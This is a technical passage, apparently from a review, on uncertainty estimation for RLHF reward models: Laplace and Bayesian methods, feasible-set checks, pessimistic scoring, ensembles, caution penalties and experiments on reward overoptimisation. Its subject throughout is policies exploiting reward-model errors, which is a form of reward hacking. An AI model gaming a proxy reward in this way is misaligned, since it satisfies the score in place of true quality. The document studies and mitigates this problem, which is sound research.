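Even with linearisation, the estimated variance still depends on which parameter setting represents the function. The settings (1, 1) and (2, 0.5) give the same function, but their gradients at x = 1 are (1, 1) and (0.5, 2). With one observation at x = 1, a noise variance of 1 and a prior variance of 1, the linearised Laplace approximation gives the output a variance of 0.67 at the first setting and 0.81 at the second. Two developers with identical reward functions could therefore report different uncertainty because their training runs ended at different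 settings.

### Small curvatures over many directions

A second-order approximation shows how quickly straight steps lose the fit. Let v be a random step in the null space, with variance s² in each direction, and let H be the matrix of second derivatives of one training output. The step has no first-order effect on that output, so the change is approximately ½vᵀHv. Its average is

½ · s² · tr(H_N),

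where H_N is the part of H within the null space and tr, the trace, is the sum of its diagonal entries. In other words, the average drift is half the step variance times the sum of the output's curvatures over all unconstrained directions. In the product model with x = 1, there is one such direction, its curvature is −1, and s is 1. The average drift is −0.5, which matches the fall from 10 to 5 at x = 10.

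Curvatures that are negligible one at a time can add up. Suppose a reward model has a million unconstrained directions, each with a curvature of −0.001 for a particular training margin, and s is 0.1. Each direction lowers the margin by an average of five millionths, so together they lower it by an average of 5. A fitted margin of 2 then becomes −3 on average, and the model predicts the wrong preference.

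The standard deviation of this drift is only 0.007. Nearly every sample has the same error, to within a few hundredths, because the small random contributions average out. A developer who looked only at the samples' spread would conclude that the data determine this margin very precisely. Checking the samples against the training data would reveal the problem, but the same kind of drift can affect a new pair, which has no label to check against.

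If half the curvatures were 0.001 and the other half −0.001, the average drift would be zero and the small standard deviation would be unchanged. A similar cancellation occurs in a fully connected ReLU network. As long as the same units stay active, the output is linear in each weight, so the curvatures over a complete set of perpendicular directions add up to zero. Their sum over the null space is therefore the negative of their sum over the constrained directions. In the product model, the null-space sum is −1 and the constrained sum is 1. The cancellation limits the drift but does not remove it, and it need not hold for networks with smoother activations or normalisation layers. Large steps also switch units on and off, which the formula does not account for.

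High dimension makes large steps hard to avoid. A random step with standard deviation s in each of m directions has a length of about s√m. If s equals the typical size of a fitted weight and nearly all directions are unconstrained, each sample is about as far from the fitted network as that network is from one with all weights at zero.

The variance that Miani and colleagues derive for their projected posterior can place samples much further from the fitted weights. It equals the squared length of the fitted weight vector divided by k, the number of constrained directions. With 220 million parameters and 22,000 comparisons, as in the smallest reward models of Eisenstein and colleagues, a typical step would be about 100 times as long as that vector. The linearised margins on the training pairs would still be exact, but a first-order approximation is a poor guide to an actual network's behaviour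 at that distance. More passes of alternating projections would not help, because they only make the straight directions more accurate.

Recalibration tests the actual network, so it is safer if the developer can afford it, though its cost varied widely in the groundwater studies.

### Separate solutions

Even perfect recalibration explores only the fits that it can reach from its starting point. A small extension of the product model shows how much this can matter. Let the margin of a pair be

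w₁(w₂a + b),

where a and b are the differences between the two responses on two features. In every training pair a is 1 and b is 0, and the raters' choices fix the margin at 1, so again w₁w₂ = 1. In a new pair a is 0 and b is 1, which makes the margin simply w₁. The fitted weights are (1, 1), and the prior is a normal distribution centred on zero with the same variance for both weights. The first three rows use steps of z along (1, −1)/√2, as before.

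| Method | Margin on training pairs | Chance of a negative margin on the new pair |
|---|---|---|
| Linearised model | 1 | 8% |
| Straight steps, actual model | 0.5 on average | 8% |
| Straight steps, then recalibration | 1 | 0% |
| Exact posterior | 1 | 50% |

Every fit has a mirror image that fits the data equally well and has the same prior probability. For example, (−1, −1) mirrors (1, 1). Half of the posterior therefore has a negative w₁, so the exact answer is 50%. Recalibration starting from (1, 1) never reaches that half, because w₁ would have to pass through zero, where the training margin is zero instead of 1. Here the most careful local method gives the most confident answer, which is also the furthest from 50%.

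The curved diffusion would fail in the same way, because Roy and colleagues count two settings as equivalent only if a smooth path of settings with identical training outputs connects them. Adding samples around (1, 1) would not help, but a second training run that happened to end near (−1, −1) would reveal the disagreement.

Many separate solutions in real networks are harmless, such as those that differ only by a swap of two hidden units. But when Eisenstein and colleagues retrained reward models, the models often selected different summaries, so separately trained networks can differ in ways that matter. Those experiments did not test whether paths of equal fit connect such networks.

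### Random samples and the worst case

A groundwater modeller can either sample parameters at random or search for the ones that make one prediction as extreme as possible. The two approaches give fairly similar answers in two dimensions but can give very different ones in a million.

Suppose again that a random step has standard deviation s in each of m unconstrained directions, and let g be the part of the new pair's gradient that lies in the null space. In the linearised model, a step v changes the margin by g · v, which has standard deviation s‖g‖. The step has a typical length of s√m. A step of that length along g would change the margin by s√m‖g‖, or √m times its standard deviation.

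With a million unconstrained directions, √m is 1,000. If the new pair's margin has a mean of 2 and a standard deviation of 0.5, nearly all random samples put it between 0.5 and 3.5. A directed step of the same length could move it to −498 or 502.

The extreme setting reached by the directed step has the same density under the prior as a typical sample, because the density of this normal distribution depends only on distance from the centre and both are equally far from it. Random sampling misses this setting because nearly all directions in a high-dimensional space are almost perpendicular to any given one. Even the most extreme of a million samples would typically lie only about five standard deviations from the mean along the step's direction.

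Random sampling estimates the probability, given the prior, that the first response has the higher reward. A directed search determines whether any allowed setting gives it the higher reward. If the search may go as far as a typical sample, it will find such a setting for almost any pair whose gradient has a noticeable component in the null space. The developer then learns little from the search except that the data leave some directions unconstrained.

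Tonkin and colleagues avoid this by limiting the whole step to three standard deviations, however many parameters the model has. For a linear model with no uncertainty in the constrained directions, their search gives the mean plus or minus three standard deviations, the same range as an estimate from random samples. The search adds information when the model is non-linear. The modeller still has to choose the limit.

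The developer also chooses the width s in each direction, and this choice doesn't change the fit to the preference data. They might give every weight the same variance regardless of the network's size, or fix the total length of a typical step. If s is 1 in each of a million directions, the typical length is 1,000. Fixing the length at 1 instead would divide every predicted standard deviation by 1,000.

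The directed calculation is partly relevant to policies, although a policy searches over responses rather than parameters. A trained reward model has a fixed parameter error, and training a policy to score highly favours responses whose gradients align with that error. Perfect alignment would give an error of 1,000 standard deviations and is very unlikely, but the largest of just 16 independent normal errors averages about 1.8 standard deviations.

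### When prior noise harms the average

A posterior can be wide for good reason and still give bad predictions. In *Dangers of Bayesian Model Averaging under Covariate Shift*, Izmailov, Nicholson and colleagues (2021) studied image classifiers that average their predictions over many sampled parameter settings, using test inputs from a different distribution than the training inputs (covariate shift). They sampled with Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, a gradient-based Markov chain method that approximates the posterior far more accurately than a Laplace approximation. The method is so slow that even their small networks took hours on eight processors designed for machine learning.

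The problem is easiest to see in MNIST, a set of handwritten digit images with a border of pixels that are black (zero) in every training image. The network multiplies the weights on these pixels by zero, so the training data cannot constrain them. If the prior treats the weights as independent, the posterior for each of these weights is its prior. When noise in a test image makes the border pixels non-zero, the network multiplies them by weights drawn at random from the prior.

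Izmailov and colleagues prove a more general version for networks whose first layer has independent normal priors. If some weighted sum of the inputs is the same in every training example, the first-layer weights keep their full prior variance along the corresponding direction. Ordinary training with weight decay sets the weights along that direction to zero, so input changes in that direction don't affect the network's output.

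The table compares ordinary training with the Bayesian average on clean and corrupted digits. The last column uses an approximation that needs less compute because it gives each weight its own independent normal distribution.

| Test images | Ordinary training | Accurate posterior sampling | Independent normal approximation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 98.5% | 98.2% | 97.9% |
| Random noise | 70.6% | 43.2% | 62.5% |
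| Changed brightness | 50.6% | 22.3% | 68.9% |
| Motion blur | 86.7% | 82.1% | 82.2% |
| Added stripe | 34.1% | 34.8% | 47.7% |

The most accurate sampler did much worse on noisy images than the independent approximation, which needs less compute. The independent approximation cannot give the weights their full prior variance along input combinations that never varied in the data without also adding variance along combinations that the data constrain. This limitation made it underestimate uncertainty in the two-feature example, but it protects the predictions on noisy images.

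A larger network from earlier work shows the same reversal. Its Bayesian average was more than five percentage points more accurate than the conventionally trained network on ordinary CIFAR-10 photographs. But on the most heavily pixelated ones, the Bayesian average classified 44% correctly, compared with 69% for the conventionally trained network.

Small training sets cause a similar problem because they leave more directions unconstrained. With 50 training digits, the Bayesian average was 53.4% accurate and ordinary training was 66.4% accurate. With 1,000 digits, the two were practically equal.

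Random weights cause this damage only when the model is non-linear. Suppose a border pixel has the value c in a test image, and its weight w has a standard normal distribution. A linear model adds wc to its output, which averages zero. A ReLU unit with no other input produces ReLU(wc), which averages about 0.4c for positive c because the unit sets negative values to zero. Later layers therefore receive a systematic error.

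Izmailov and colleagues accordingly find that models linear in their parameters mostly avoid the problem. In the two-feature reward model, widening the prior along (1, −1) moves the averaged preference probability towards 50% but never past it, so the predicted winner stays the same. The linearised network's predicted winner also stays the same, because its average output equals its fitted output.

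Izmailov and colleagues argue that a good method should not lose confidence in many of the corrupted images, because they are still easy to recognise, even if their unfamiliarity might seem to justify the Bayesian average's uncertainty. With a small network on corrupted photographs, the Bayesian average gave better probabilities on average than a single trained network, but much worse ones than an ensemble of ten networks under heavy corruption. For the strongest pixelation and one kind of noise, its probabilities were worse than even the single network's.

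The ensemble was robust because weight decay shrinks the same unconstrained weights towards zero in all ten members. As with the ten developers in the linear example, this also prevents the ensemble's spread from reflecting uncertainty about a feature that the comparisons never tested.

### A prior that follows the data

The remedy that Izmailov and colleagues propose is to change the prior on the first layer. Their "EmpCov" prior is a normal distribution with mean zero and covariance

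αΣ + εI,

where Σ is the covariance of the training inputs, α sets the overall scale and ε is a small positive number. Where the inputs vary a lot, the weights get a wide prior. Where the inputs never vary, the prior variance is only ε, so the samples stay close to zero. The prior uses the inputs but not their labels.

This made the Bayesian average much more robust for a fully connected network on digits and a convolutional network on photographs, and often about as good as an ensemble. But the average still did worse than ordinary training on photographs with altered contrast, and a convolutional network on digits needed a further change to its prior.

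The new prior also failed to help when the training data contained a misleading feature. Izmailov and colleagues added ten pixels to the training digits. These pixels identified the correct answer perfectly but were absent at test time. The fully connected network was 90.8% accurate with the standard prior and 87.0% accurate with the new one. The misleading pixels varied strongly in training, so the new prior allowed them large weights.

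For reward models, the assumption behind this prior can hide the uncertainty that a developer wants to measure. In the two-feature example, the training pairs differ by (1, 1), or by (−1, −1) with the responses in reverse order. With random ordering, the differences have mean zero and never vary along (1, −1), so the EmpCov prior would give that direction a variance of ε. If ε is 0.01, the margin on the new pair has a mean of about −2 and a standard deviation of 0.28. The developer would be almost certain that the longer response is better, although the comparisons contain no evidence about it.

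It is sensible to assume that an untested direction doesn't matter if it describes the border of a photograph, but not if it describes the trade-off between correctness and length. The covariance of the inputs is not enough to distinguish these cases, so someone has to decide which untested features could plausibly affect quality.

### Checking every reward function that fits

With only a few features, a developer can examine every reward function that fits instead of sampling. Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and Brunskill (2026), in *Specifying Reward Functions for RL Without Environment Sampling*, do this for tasks such as setting pandemic restrictions and giving insulin to a diabetes patient. Their method, EARS, starts with a structured conversation between two instances of a language model, which produces a small set of measurable features. For the pandemic task, these might include the share of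 people who are critically ill and the severity of the restrictions. The reward is a weighted sum of the features.

EARS then learns the weights from preferences between imagined outcomes, which are lists of feature totals. One version assumes that the preferences contain no noise, so the preferred outcome must always have the higher reward. It also requires every weight to lie between −1 and 1. The weights that meet all these conditions form the feasible set.

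To compare two new outcomes, EARS calculates the smallest and largest reward difference over the feasible set. It finds each value by solving a linear program, which computers can do exactly. If the two values have the same sign, every feasible reward function ranks the outcomes the same way. If the signs differ, the pair is contested, and EARS measures the disagreement by the distance between the two values. It then collects a preference on the most contested pair among the candidates it has generated.

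In the two-feature reward model, suppose raters always prefer the response that is one unit more correct and one unit longer, so the weights must have a positive sum. For the new pair that differs by (1, −3), the margin can be anything between about −4 and 4, so the pair is contested.

Now suppose raters also prefer a response that is one unit more correct and one unit shorter. This settles a pair that differs by (2, 1), although nobody has compared it. Because (2, 1) equals 1.5 × (1, 1) + 0.5 × (1, −1), its margin must be positive if the margins for (1, 1) and (1, −1) are both positive. The pair that differs by (1, −3) remains contested, with a margin between about −2 and 4. If raters also preferred a response that is one unit more correct and five units shorter, that would settle the pair in favour of the shorter, more correct response.

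This check is more conclusive than any of the sampling methods because it needs no probability distribution over the weights and can't miss a separate solution. But it depends on noiseless preferences. If 88 raters choose one response and 12 choose the other, the conditions contradict each other and no weights satisfy them all. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues consider the assumption more suitable for labels from a language model, and they take the majority answer from three queries. For preferences with Bradley-Terry noise, they instead use an ensemble to measure disagreement.

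The check also becomes less useful as the number of features grows. In general, a pair is settled only if its difference is a sum of positive multiples of the differences that raters have already judged. With millions of weights and a few thousand comparisons, almost no new pair meets this condition, so the feasible reward functions give conflicting rankings for nearly all of them. An unrestricted directed search is uninformative for the same reason.

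An experiment with the noisy version of EARS shows a related problem with using too many features. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues replaced the designed features with the raw variables that describe the environment (96 in the insulin task). The rank correlation between the learned and true rewards on 500 simulated runs fell from 0.74 to 0.44 for one true reward function and from 0.71 to 0.07 for another. They attribute the drop to the algorithm repeatedly choosing pairs that differed in irrelevant variables, where disagreement was high but resolving it gave no useful information.

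Using few features is also risky, because the check covers only reward functions built from those features. In the example, the pair that differs by (2, 1) is settled only if correctness and length are all that matter. Suppose the developer adds politeness, on which none of the compared responses differed. If the more correct, longer response is also one unit less polite, the pair is contested again.

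## Choosing outputs when reward models disagree

A developer who knows how far a reward model's scores could vary still has to choose a response. The usual proposal is pessimistic scoring, which lowers each response's score by an amount that grows with its uncertainty. Yang and colleagues did this in best-of-n sampling, using Laplace variances, and Banerjee and colleagues built a related adjustment into policy training. Both methods improved results, but the experiments don't establish when the penalty should help, or how much is lost when the unusual response was the better one.

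### What a lower bound guarantees

The basic theory comes from Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2023), in *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons*. They study a reward that is linear in fixed features and a developer who fits its weights to Bradley-Terry comparisons. With m features and n comparisons, they prove that the typical error in the training margins is, with high probability, at most a constant times

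√(m/n) / γ,

plus a small term from regularisation. Here γ is the smallest value that p(1 − p) can take, given a limit on how large the margins can be.

This error shrinks as comparisons accumulate, but only in the directions that the comparisons test. In the two-feature example, the comparisons reduce the error in the sum of the weights but not in their difference.

Zhu and colleagues then show how a developer who picks the highest-scoring response can fail. Their example has four possible responses and true weights of (−1, 0.1), omitting the weight on a third feature that is zero for all four.

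| Response | Features | True reward |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1, 1) | −0.9 |
| 2 | (1, 0) | −1 |
| 3 | (0, 0) | 0 |
| 4 | (0, 1) | 0.1 |

Raters compare responses 1 and 2 many times, which determines the second weight well, but they compare responses 2 and 3 only once. The true margin in that comparison is −1, so the rater has a 27% chance of preferring response 2 anyway. If that happens, the fitted first weight is positive, and the developer picks response 1 or 2, each of which is worse than response 4 by at least 1. More comparisons of responses 1 and 2, however many, would not change this.

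Using a lower confidence bound, which subtracts a penalty for uncertainty from each score, fixes this failure. The score of response 4 relative to response 3 depends only on the second weight, so its penalty shrinks as data accumulate. The scores of responses 1 and 2 relative to response 3 depend on a weight that raters tested only once, so their penalties stay large. As long as the penalty is large enough to allow for the true weight, the developer's expected loss falls in proportion to 1/√n.

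The guarantee requires the comparisons to cover the best policy's responses, but not those of every bad policy. It also holds relative to any other policy whose responses the comparisons cover. So if the best answer is unlike anything that raters compared, the developer can count only on a result nearly as good as the best well-covered alternative.

The theory doesn't supply a usable penalty for a language model. With 4,096 features, 22,000 comparisons and margins of at most 4, γ is about 0.018 and the expression above equals 24, six times the largest possible margin, even before multiplying by the unspecified constant. For non-linear rewards, Zhu and colleagues can prove only a bound with an extra term that depends on the reward's curvature and doesn't vanish with more data. Developers therefore have to choose the penalty's strength by experiment.

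### The choice of a reference response

The uncertainty in a response's margin depends on which response it is compared with, and pessimism can favour whichever response serves as the reference. In the two-feature example, the short correct response scores 2 below the long one, and the margin between them has a standard deviation of 2.83. If the developer subtracts one standard deviation from each response's margin over the reference, the long response scores −0.83 when the short one is the reference, and the short response scores −4.83 when the long one is. The reference itself scores 0, so it is chosen in both cases.

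If the long response is the reference, its relative score is 0 and the short one's is −2 − 2.83 = −4.83, so the developer picks the long response. If the short response is the reference, its relative score is 0 and the long one's is 2 − 2.83 = −0.83, so the developer picks the short response, even though the data and the posterior haven't changed.

Subtracting a reference is still better than penalising the uncertainty of raw scores, which can come from features that all the responses share. Zhu and colleagues suggest using the most common feature vector in the data as the reference. This is sensible when raters have mostly compared acceptable responses, but it also makes the method favour ordinary responses.

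### Overoptimisation with a simulated judge

Testing whether pessimism helps requires a measure of true quality, but having people rate every response would cost too much. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) introduced the standard substitute, a fixed "gold" reward model used in place of human raters. The gold model labelled the comparisons used to train smaller "proxy" reward models, then scored the responses to which the proxies gave high scores.

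As optimisation continued, the gold score first rose roughly with the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy, then levelled off or fell. For reinforcement learning, they fitted the curve

R(d) = d(α − β log d),

where d is the square root of the KL divergence. The constants α and β depend on the size of the proxy and its training set, and this β is unrelated to the KL penalty's weight. The formula has a simple consequence. Whatever the constants, the gain peaks at log d = α/β − 1 and returns to zero at log d = α/β. The policy has then lost everything it gained, at about 7.4 times the KL divergence of the peak. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the same formula also fits DPO and similar methods.

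Gao and colleagues also found that reinforcement learning took more KL divergence than best-of-n, both to reach its peak gold score and to decline from it. Adding a KL penalty raised the proxy score at a given divergence but did not measurably raise the gold score. In their experiments, the penalty was therefore no better than stopping earlier.

The amount of preference data affects how far a developer can safely optimise. *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) tested this using a 70-billion-parameter gold model and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters. The experiments varied the number of comparisons from 600 to 300,000 and drew up to 8,192 candidates for each of 128 test prompts. The highest gold score under best-of-n grew roughly with the square root of the logarithm of the number of comparisons. For the smallest proxy without label noise,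 this formula explained 99.2% of the variation, compared with 99.0% for a plain logarithm and 57.1% for growth in direct proportion to the data.

Their theory predicts this slow growth. It treats each response's quality as an independent draw from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, and proves that no method can gain more than

σ√(2 · min{K, log(1 + 2pM)}),

where K is the KL divergence allowed, M is the number of comparisons and p is the share of all responses that suit a given prompt. With p = 1, increasing the data from 3,000 to 300,000 comparisons raises the data limit by only 24%. Once K exceeds the logarithm, further optimisation cannot help.

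Under this theory, a comparison provides no information about responses that nobody compared, so each uncompared response has its own unconstrained direction. Real reward models generalise, and those in the experiment had to, because the test prompts did not appear in training. The close fit is therefore better evidence for the shape of the curve than for the theory's explanation of it. Aouad and colleagues also used the gold scores to find the best number of candidates, which a developer without a gold model could not do.

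### Cautious ensembles

In *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023), Coste, Anwar and colleagues used a simulated judge to test three ways of combining the scores of an ensemble's members: the mean, the minimum (worst case), and the mean minus a multiple of the variance. Suppose that multiple is 0.1 and three reward models score two responses as follows.

| | Scores | Mean | Minimum | Mean − 0.1 × variance |
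|---|---|---|---|---|
| Response A | 2, 6, 10 | 6 | 2 | 4.4 |
| Response B | 5, 5, 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |

The mean selects A, and the other two rules select B. With a weight of 0.05, the variance penalty would select A as well.

Coste and colleagues found that the two cautious rules practically eliminated overoptimisation in best-of-n and improved performance by up to 70%. In reinforcement learning, they reduced overoptimisation, and adding a small KL penalty to them prevented it. The researchers also repeated the tests with a quarter of the labels wrong, to imitate human disagreement.

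Eisenstein and colleagues, by contrast, found that the minimum usually did slightly worse than the plain mean. One likely reason is that their best-of-n tests stopped at 64 candidates, before overoptimisation began, so a cautious rule had less damage to prevent. As in the Laplace experiment, the simulated labels leave out human raters' systematic mistakes, and none of the three rules can correct an error that all the reward models share.

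### Penalising unfamiliar responses

Training several reward models is expensive. Yu, Wu and Block (2026), in *From Curiosity to Caution*, estimate uncertainty with a single reward model and a second, smaller network. The method works as follows:

1. Take a trained reward model and freeze it.
2. Let the policy write ordinary responses to a set of training prompts.
3. Train the second network, the predictor, to reproduce the features that an intermediate layer of the reward model computes for those responses.
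4. For each new candidate, measure the squared distance between the predicted and actual features.
5. Subtract a multiple of that distance from the reward, and choose the candidate with the highest result.

The predictor should predict well on responses like those it was trained on and poorly on others. Reinforcement learning researchers have long used such prediction errors as a bonus for exploring unfamiliar situations. Yu and colleagues use the error as a penalty instead and call this "caution".

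The penalty differs from predictive spread. The predictor learns from the policy's responses and never uses the preference data, so it can't distinguish an unusual feature that raters have judged many times from one they have never seen. It also doesn't estimate how much the reward could change.

Yu and colleagues tested the method on a 3-billion-parameter Llama policy and a small public reward model. They trained the predictor only on responses to GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. MATH-500 contains harder mathematics, and BigBench-Hard contains reasoning tasks from other fields. The table gives the percentage of correct answers at the number of candidates that gave the best result and at 512 candidates.

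| Selection by | GSM8K, best | GSM8K, 512 | MATH-500, best | MATH-500, 512 | BigBench-Hard, best | BigBench-Hard, 512 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward model | 79.3 | 71.5 | 11.5 | 8.5 | 17.3 | 1.7 |
| Penalty alone | 81.3 | 80.3 | 13.6 | 11.9 | 22.9 | 22.1 |
| Both | 82.6 | 81.1 | 12.3 | 10.1 | 18.5 | 11.0 |

On GSM8K with 512 candidates, the penalty raised accuracy from 71.5% to 81.1%. Some overoptimisation remained, since accuracy was still 1.5 points below its peak. The gain also depended on training the predictor to reproduce the reward model's own features. In a separate sweep, the best accuracy at 512 candidates was 81.0% with those features and 74.9% with features from a random network, as in the original exploration method.

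Compared with simpler predictors, those with the reward model's full architecture had roughly half the prediction error but gave lower accuracy on GSM8K. Yu and colleagues suggest that the more flexible networks could also reproduce the features of unusual responses, so those responses escaped the penalty.

### A linear model of caution

Yu and colleagues support the method with a simplified analysis. They represent each response by a vector of features and assume that the vectors of typical responses lie in a subspace V. The true and learned rewards are both linear. The true reward depends only on the part of the vector in V, and the learned reward matches it on V. All of the learned reward's error therefore comes from the part of the vector outside V, and the ideal penalty is proportional to the length of that part.

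In the simplest case, a response has a typical feature x and an unusual feature z, which are independent standard normal variables. The true quality is x, and the learned reward is x + z. The best of 512 candidates has an average quality of 3.04. Choosing the candidate with the highest learned reward gives an average quality of 2.15, which is 71% of the best. With 16 candidates, the averages are 1.77 and 1.25, and the ratio is again 71%.

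True quality therefore keeps rising with the number of candidates, even without the penalty. The linear model explains why selection falls short of the best available response, but not why accuracy on GSM8K fell. A decline requires something else, such as a non-linear reward model or rare responses with very large errors.

Yu and colleagues prove that, with the penalty, the average shortfall stays below a constant regardless of the number of candidates. In this example, a penalty of |z| keeps the average shortfall to at most 0.80. With 512 candidates, this guarantees an average quality of at least 2.24, and the value computed numerically is about 2.89.

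The result relies heavily on the assumption that true quality doesn't depend on z. Under this assumption, unusual features contribute only error, so rejecting a response because it is unusual can never reject a better kind of answer. An earlier method by Audrey Huang and colleagues keeps the distribution of selected responses close to the policy. Yu and colleagues criticise it as too conservative because it treats all unusual responses alike, but their own ideal penalty also treats every direction outside V alike.

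### Why the penalty did better alone

On MATH-500 and BigBench-Hard, the penalty worked best without the reward model. Yu and colleagues attribute this to the difficulty of the problems. They say the reward model could no longer identify good reasoning and gave higher scores to answers that merely looked thorough, so including its score made the results worse.

That explanation is plausible, but formatting probably also played a part. The GSM8K prompts required the policy to end with the final number in a specified form. In Yu and colleagues' examples, the reward model gave higher scores to long, incorrect answers that ignored this instruction, while the penalty favoured concise answers that followed it. They note that most responses to easier problems contain the correct answer but some don't follow the format, and that the penalty filters those out.

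The results on BigBench-Hard support the same interpretation. Many of its questions are multiple choice or yes-or-no, so random guessing should score well above 1.7%. Accuracy that low suggests the reward model often selected responses from which the scoring program could not extract an answer. A predictor trained on well-formatted mathematics could avoid many such responses without detecting any error in the reward.

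Even on GSM8K, the penalty alone reached 80.3% with 512 candidates, so the reward model added only 0.8 points. Yu and colleagues do not report a useful control, which would be to discard badly formatted responses and then select by reward alone. The experiment shows that rejecting unfamiliar responses helps on these tasks. It is much weaker evidence that the penalty measures uncertainty about quality, especially for open-ended writing, which has no format check or single correct answer.

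### Training on disputed responses

A developer can look for responses on which reward models disagree and use them as training data, instead of avoiding them. Bukharin, Qian and colleagues do this in *Adversarial Training of Reward Models* (2025). They use reinforcement learning to train a policy to write responses that one reward model scores highly and others do not. They then add these responses to the preference data as the worse member of each pair and retrain the reward model. They report that policies trained against the new reward model were more stable and performed better.

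This resembles the groundwater modellers' directed search, except that it searches over outputs instead of parameters. It also adds kinds of comparisons that the original data lacked. In the two-feature example, one reward model might have weights of (0, 2) and score a very long, incorrect response highly, while another has weights of (2, 0) and scores it poorly. A new comparison in which that response loses would constrain the direction (1, −1).

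The weak point is that the label may be wrong, because disagreement shows only that at least one reward model is wrong. If the model that gave the high score was right, retraining teaches it to reject a good but unusual response. The models then agree, so their scores no longer reveal the mistake. Having people check a sample of the disputed responses would reduce this risk. The search also cannot find responses that all the reward models overrate.

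Yu and colleagues object more generally to improving the reward model because nobody can list every way of exploiting it. Retraining corrects weaknesses found by a search, whereas a penalty on unfamiliar responses can also cover weaknesses nobody has found yet. The two methods could complement each other, since retraining on an unusual but good response can also remove its penalty.

### When conservative training increased the damage

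In *Pessimism's Paradox*, Sahoo, Chadha and colleagues (2026) report a result that seems to count against caution. They trained a 14-billion-parameter Qwen policy with DPO at three values of β, the setting that controls how strongly training keeps the policy near its starting point. They then continued with reinforcement learning on GSM8K, using the average score of three 1.7-billion-parameter reward models as the reward.

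The measure of damage compares how much the reward and true accuracy have each grown relative to their starting values. It sums the difference over training, counting only the periods when the reward had grown more.

| β in DPO | Damage | Mean disagreement between reward models |
|---|---|---|
| 0.310 | 31.1 | 1.80 |
| 1.000 | 43.0 | 2.03 |
| 2.379 | 145.8 | 2.09 |

Sahoo and colleagues conclude that more conservative training made the policy more prone to exploit the reward models later. But they report only one run at each of three settings of β. If β had no effect, the three results would still be in increasing order one time in six, so their claim of statistical significance is wrong.

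The comparison also doesn't isolate the first stage of training, because β changed the strength of the KL penalty during reinforcement learning too. The measure of damage is fragile. The reward was behind accuracy for most of training, and the difference reached −3 million for the least conservative policy. That number probably comes from dividing by a starting accuracy of zero, with only a tiny constant to prevent an error. If so, the huge negative values reflect an improvement in accuracy.

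The proposed mechanism has little support. Sahoo and colleagues argue that a high β makes the policy's responses less varied and pushes them away from the reward models' training data. In their measurements, variety was almost the same at all three settings, and the most conservative policy's responses were closest to the training data. They also derive the opposite relationship in their appendix, where a higher β makes responses more varied.

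Even if the finding holds up, it concerns a different kind of conservatism from the one Coste, Yu and their colleagues studied, so it would not contradict their results. Sahoo and colleagues kept the policy near its starting point during the first stage, then maximised the average reward in the second without lowering it where the reward models disagreed. If disagreement does rise with the damage, penalising disagreement might have helped, but they did not test this. Their result is a reason not to assume that a cautious start protects a policy during later training. Gao and colleagues give better evidence for a similar point, since their KL penalty did not improve the true score at a given distance from the starting policy.

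### The cost of rejecting good unusual responses

The linear model of caution can also show how much a penalty lowers true quality when its main assumption is false. Suppose again that the learned reward is x + z, but that the unusual feature z is either irrelevant to true quality or exactly as valuable as its weight in the learned reward. The next table gives the average true quality of the response selected from 512 candidates. The last column assumes both possibilities are equally likely.

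| Selection rule | z is irrelevant | z matters | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learned reward, x + z | 2.15 | 4.30 | 3.23 |
| With penalty, x + z − \|z\| | 2.89 | 3.59 | 3.24 |
| Half weight on z, x + z/2 | 2.72 | 4.08 | 3.40 |
| Ignoring z, x | 3.04 | 3.04 | 3.04 |

The penalty gains 0.74 when the unusual feature, z, is irrelevant and loses 0.71 when z matters, so its average gain here is close to zero. The best rule gives z half its learned weight, which is the average weight across the two cases.

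Aouad and colleagues use the following fact in one of their proofs. If each response's score is its average true reward given the data, then the selected response's expected score equals its expected true reward, whatever rule the developer used to select it. Choosing the highest-scoring response then maximizes expected true reward, and no further penalty can improve it.

Penalties still help in practice because ordinary reward models do not produce such averages. The part of their weights that the data do not determine can be left over from random initialization, and choosing the highest-scoring of many responses favours those whose scores it happens to inflate. A penalty reduces this effect, and so does averaging over models trained from different initializations. But an error in the prior, or one shared by every ensemble member, would remain in the average.

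Lowering a correctly averaged score makes sense only when a bad response does more harm than its score reflects. Suppose an unusual response is better than a familiar one by 1 on average, with a standard deviation of 2. A developer who subtracts one standard deviation rejects it, although it has a 69% chance of being better and a 6.7% chance of being worse by more than 2. Rejecting it is worthwhile only if an outcome that bad causes at least 15 units of harm beyond what the score reflects. Dangerous medical advice might do that much harm, unlike a wrong answer to a school mathematics problem.

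If the choice can wait, a developer doesn't have to accept either risk. Zhu and colleagues point out that a developer can also use the quantity behind their penalty to choose the next pair for raters to compare, which is the pair whose feature difference the existing data cover worst. A few such ratings can show whether an unusual response should be chosen, whereas a penalty keeps or rejects it without new evidence.
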